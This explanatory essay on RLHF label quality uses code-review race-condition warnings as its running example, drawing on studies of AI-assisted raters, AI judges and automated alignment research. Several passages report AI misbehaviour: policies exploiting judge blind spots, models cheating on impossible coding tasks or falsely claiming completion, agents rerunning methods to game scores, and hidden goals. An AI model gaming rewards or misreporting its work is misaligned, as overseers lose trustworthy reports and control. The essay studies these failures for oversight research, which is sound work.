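Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a reward model's own mistakes to choose what to relabel. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets. In the first stage, people labelled a trusted set under strict rules. These labellers had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI assistant run code to test it, but they made the final judgement themselves. Language models labelled a larger set, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

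The researchers trained a reward model on the AI-labelled set and tested it on the human-labelled one. For each pair it ranked wrongly, they retrieved the eight most similar pairs from an unchecked pool and had language models label those too. They repeated this eight times and collected about a million pairs. In the second stage, they used two reward models to filter or relabel the rest without further human work, leaving 26 million pairs in the training data.

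One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3% across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. On RM-Bench, which tests resistance to misleading style, the smaller model scored 82.6% and the larger one 75.4%. Liu and colleagues also compared published variants of an older 27-billion-parameter reward model, and none with a modified loss beat the original on average. This supports spending money on better labels before trying new losses, although the comparison of variants covers only one family of models.

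The search for similar pairs would work well for race conditions, provided the trusted set contains some for the search to start from. A random set of 1,000 pairs would include about ten, and if the reward model ranked all of them wrongly, each round would find up to 80 more to label. The second stage has a similar weakness. It keeps pairs without relabelling them when the reward model is confident enough, so wrong labels would remain if the model confidently scored reviews that leave out race conditions higher.

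### Taking the class out of the preference reward

When a program can check a finding, developers don't need raters to decide whether it is true. For the code-review model, the training software can run simultaneous withdrawals and give a separate reward to reviews that report a confirmed race condition. Raters can still judge clarity and tone.

Deleting the race-condition pairs from the preference data may not be enough, because the reward model could still penalise the warnings for resembling others that raters couldn't check. A safer approach is to remove the sentences about race conditions from each review before the reward model scores it, then add the separate reward. With β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.1 for a confirmed report would raise the reporting rate from 50% to 73%, and 0.3 would raise it to 95%.

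False warnings need a penalty, or the model will report race conditions everywhere. But if the test triggers only half of the real race conditions, penalising every unconfirmed warning would punish many true ones. It would be better to penalise only warnings that a specialist or a proof has shown to be false, and give the rest no reward or penalty.

### Helping raters with AI

When software can't verify a finding, an AI assistant can give raters more information for judging it. OpenAI's CriticGPT found many more planted bugs than contractors did alone. But raters may copy an assistant's mistakes, and several recent trials have measured how often this happens.

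In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways for raters at Google DeepMind to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, nine of them with assistance. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted raters. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, however, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

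The researchers then showed different parts of the AI fact-checker's work to people rating the difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations helped most. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, they raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, raters' accuracy was 64.0% with them and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

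Combining the fact-checker with raters who saw the quotations gave 91.3% accuracy overall. Part of this gain probably came from practice, since the comparison group had rated the sentences earlier. In a later round, combining the fact-checker with experienced raters who had no assistance gave 90.3%. The quotations no longer helped these raters, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy.

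Other trials found that assistance helped mainly when the AI was already right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it had low confidence in. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

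*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions about facts, bias, deception and unsafe actions. Some raters saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, with a short reason for each. The majority answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without this assistance and 61.7% with it. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with assistance. A second kind of assistance, in which Gemini split each question into smaller ones and answered most of them, produced a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though overall accuracy rose to 64.5%.

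Offering raters alternative answers didn't solve the problem. On a set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of its two alternatives was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. The researchers warn that their comparison of conditions doesn't establish cause, and the assistants couldn't search the web. Still, a fall of this size would matter in RLHF. If assistance lowered the detection rate for race conditions from 36.7% to 20.6%, the reward gap would change from +0.08 to −0.31.

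*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a more successful case. Default judgments are court decisions against people who didn't respond to a lawsuit, and reviewers check each case against a list of requirements. Reviewers working alone did worse than the AI on every requirement, but with its help they did better than the AI alone on most requirements. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but accepted some. The recommendations may have been easier to check because reviewers had a fixed list of requirements rather than an open question.

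For race conditions, the safest assistance is probably evidence the rater can check, such as the relevant lines from both files and the output of a test. The developer should compare raters with and without the assistant, and look separately at the cases where the assistant is wrong.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

Some developers replace human raters with a language model that chooses between outputs. This removes mistakes caused by fatigue, boredom and a three-minute limit. Running each pair in both orders cancels a preference for one side of the screen, and the model is cheap enough to read every file in a program.

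AI judges can still make errors about content, because they learned from human text and often from human ratings. If those ratings favoured agreeable answers or discouraged warnings that are hard to check, the judge may do the same. A second AI judge may help less than expected, because its errors can overlap with those of the first. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, against 0.41 between a model and the human raters. If the right answer were always chosen when either source gave it, a model and a human committee would reach 78–79% accuracy, and the two models together 74.9%.

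AI judges can also strengthen an existing error by repeating it more consistently than human raters do. If 58% of human raters prefer the review that omits the race condition, the reward gap is −0.32. A judge that prefers it in 95% of such pairs produces a gap of −2.94. Consistency also helps when the judge is right, so developers should test an AI judge on code with planted bugs and on clean copies before it labels anything.

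Using a model as the judge also introduces new errors. When the judge and the policy come from the same model, the policy may write reviews that omit exactly the bugs the judge can't detect. A policy can also learn phrases that raise the judge's score but would not impress a person. Jain and colleagues argue that a mixed team of people and AI should be harder to exploit in this way, and that people will still be needed to say what they value and to catch a model that deliberately sabotages its ratings.

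Developers could send only the judge's uncertain cases to people, as the fact-checking study did. This works when the judge's confidence is low on the items it gets wrong. If the judge is confident that every race-condition warning is a false alarm, none of them will reach a specialist. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and types of assistance, and even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

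### When nobody can supply a reference label

All these corrections depend on someone or something being right about the finding. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers research where this may not hold. It is about the plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems act as people intend. At the end of each round of research, the agents and human researchers would estimate the probability that the next, more capable agent is secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

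Researchers have to check this estimate using indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, because they can't deploy a dangerous system to see what happens. They then have to judge how much that evidence proves. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear standard of success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

One argument is that training on human approval will concentrate errors where reviewers are weakest. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 100 that they catch 10% of the time. If the agent learns to avoid every error that reviewers catch, 10 of the first kind and 90 of the second remain. There are half as many errors, but 90% of them are of a kind that reviewers usually miss, so the reports look much better than they are. The argument implies that the remaining errors would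 be harder to find, not that AI research would contain more errors than human research.

Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a test file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for. Agents could also produce more work than people can read carefully, or use arguments people can't follow.

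Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the papers all rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, all ten can be wrong 20% of the time. Agents that share weights, data or a reward model are likely to share errors, and reviewers share biases too.

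Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for such work. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a better test. But nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over unless they can grade the harder task. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, practising on them may not help. Researchers could answer this objection with a good theory of how models generalise, but they don't have one yet.

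The other way, known as scalable oversight, is to improve the grading by breaking a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person needs to judge only one disputed step. But some steps still require difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Existing methods also have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. The researchers accept that dividing the question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

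The paper makes an argument but doesn't test it experimentally. Its evidence from current systems includes developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are relatively easy to catch, so they don't show that undetectable ones are common. The researchers suggest testing their argument on tasks that experts can grade and other people can't. Reviews of code with race conditions would be suitable, because specialists could supply the reference labels and ordinary raters could supply the training labels.

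### Tasks that benchmarks can score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports results from alignment work that is much easier to grade. In the study, part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, AI agents were given ten known failures, including deception and agreement with users' mistakes, to reduce in small open models. The agents proposed and tried training methods, and a separate program scored them without the agents ever seeing the test questions.

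Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. A developer could score classes of findings in the same way. If a code-review model closed 0.6 of the gap on two classes and none of it on race conditions, the ordinary average would be 0.4 and the geometric mean would be zero.

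For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents hadn't known about. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' methods scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts.

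The agents sometimes cheated despite the precautions. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

The study's check for side effects was also fairly weak. A method failed the check only if a model had clearly become worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and the check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a drop in all ten cases is hard to attribute to chance.

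These results don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, because the agents worked on problems that people had already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction and say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Their benchmarks also depend on judgement, since AI models grade some of the answers and people chose what to test. If nobody has recognised a failure, there is no benchmark for it, so the agents would have no score to improve.
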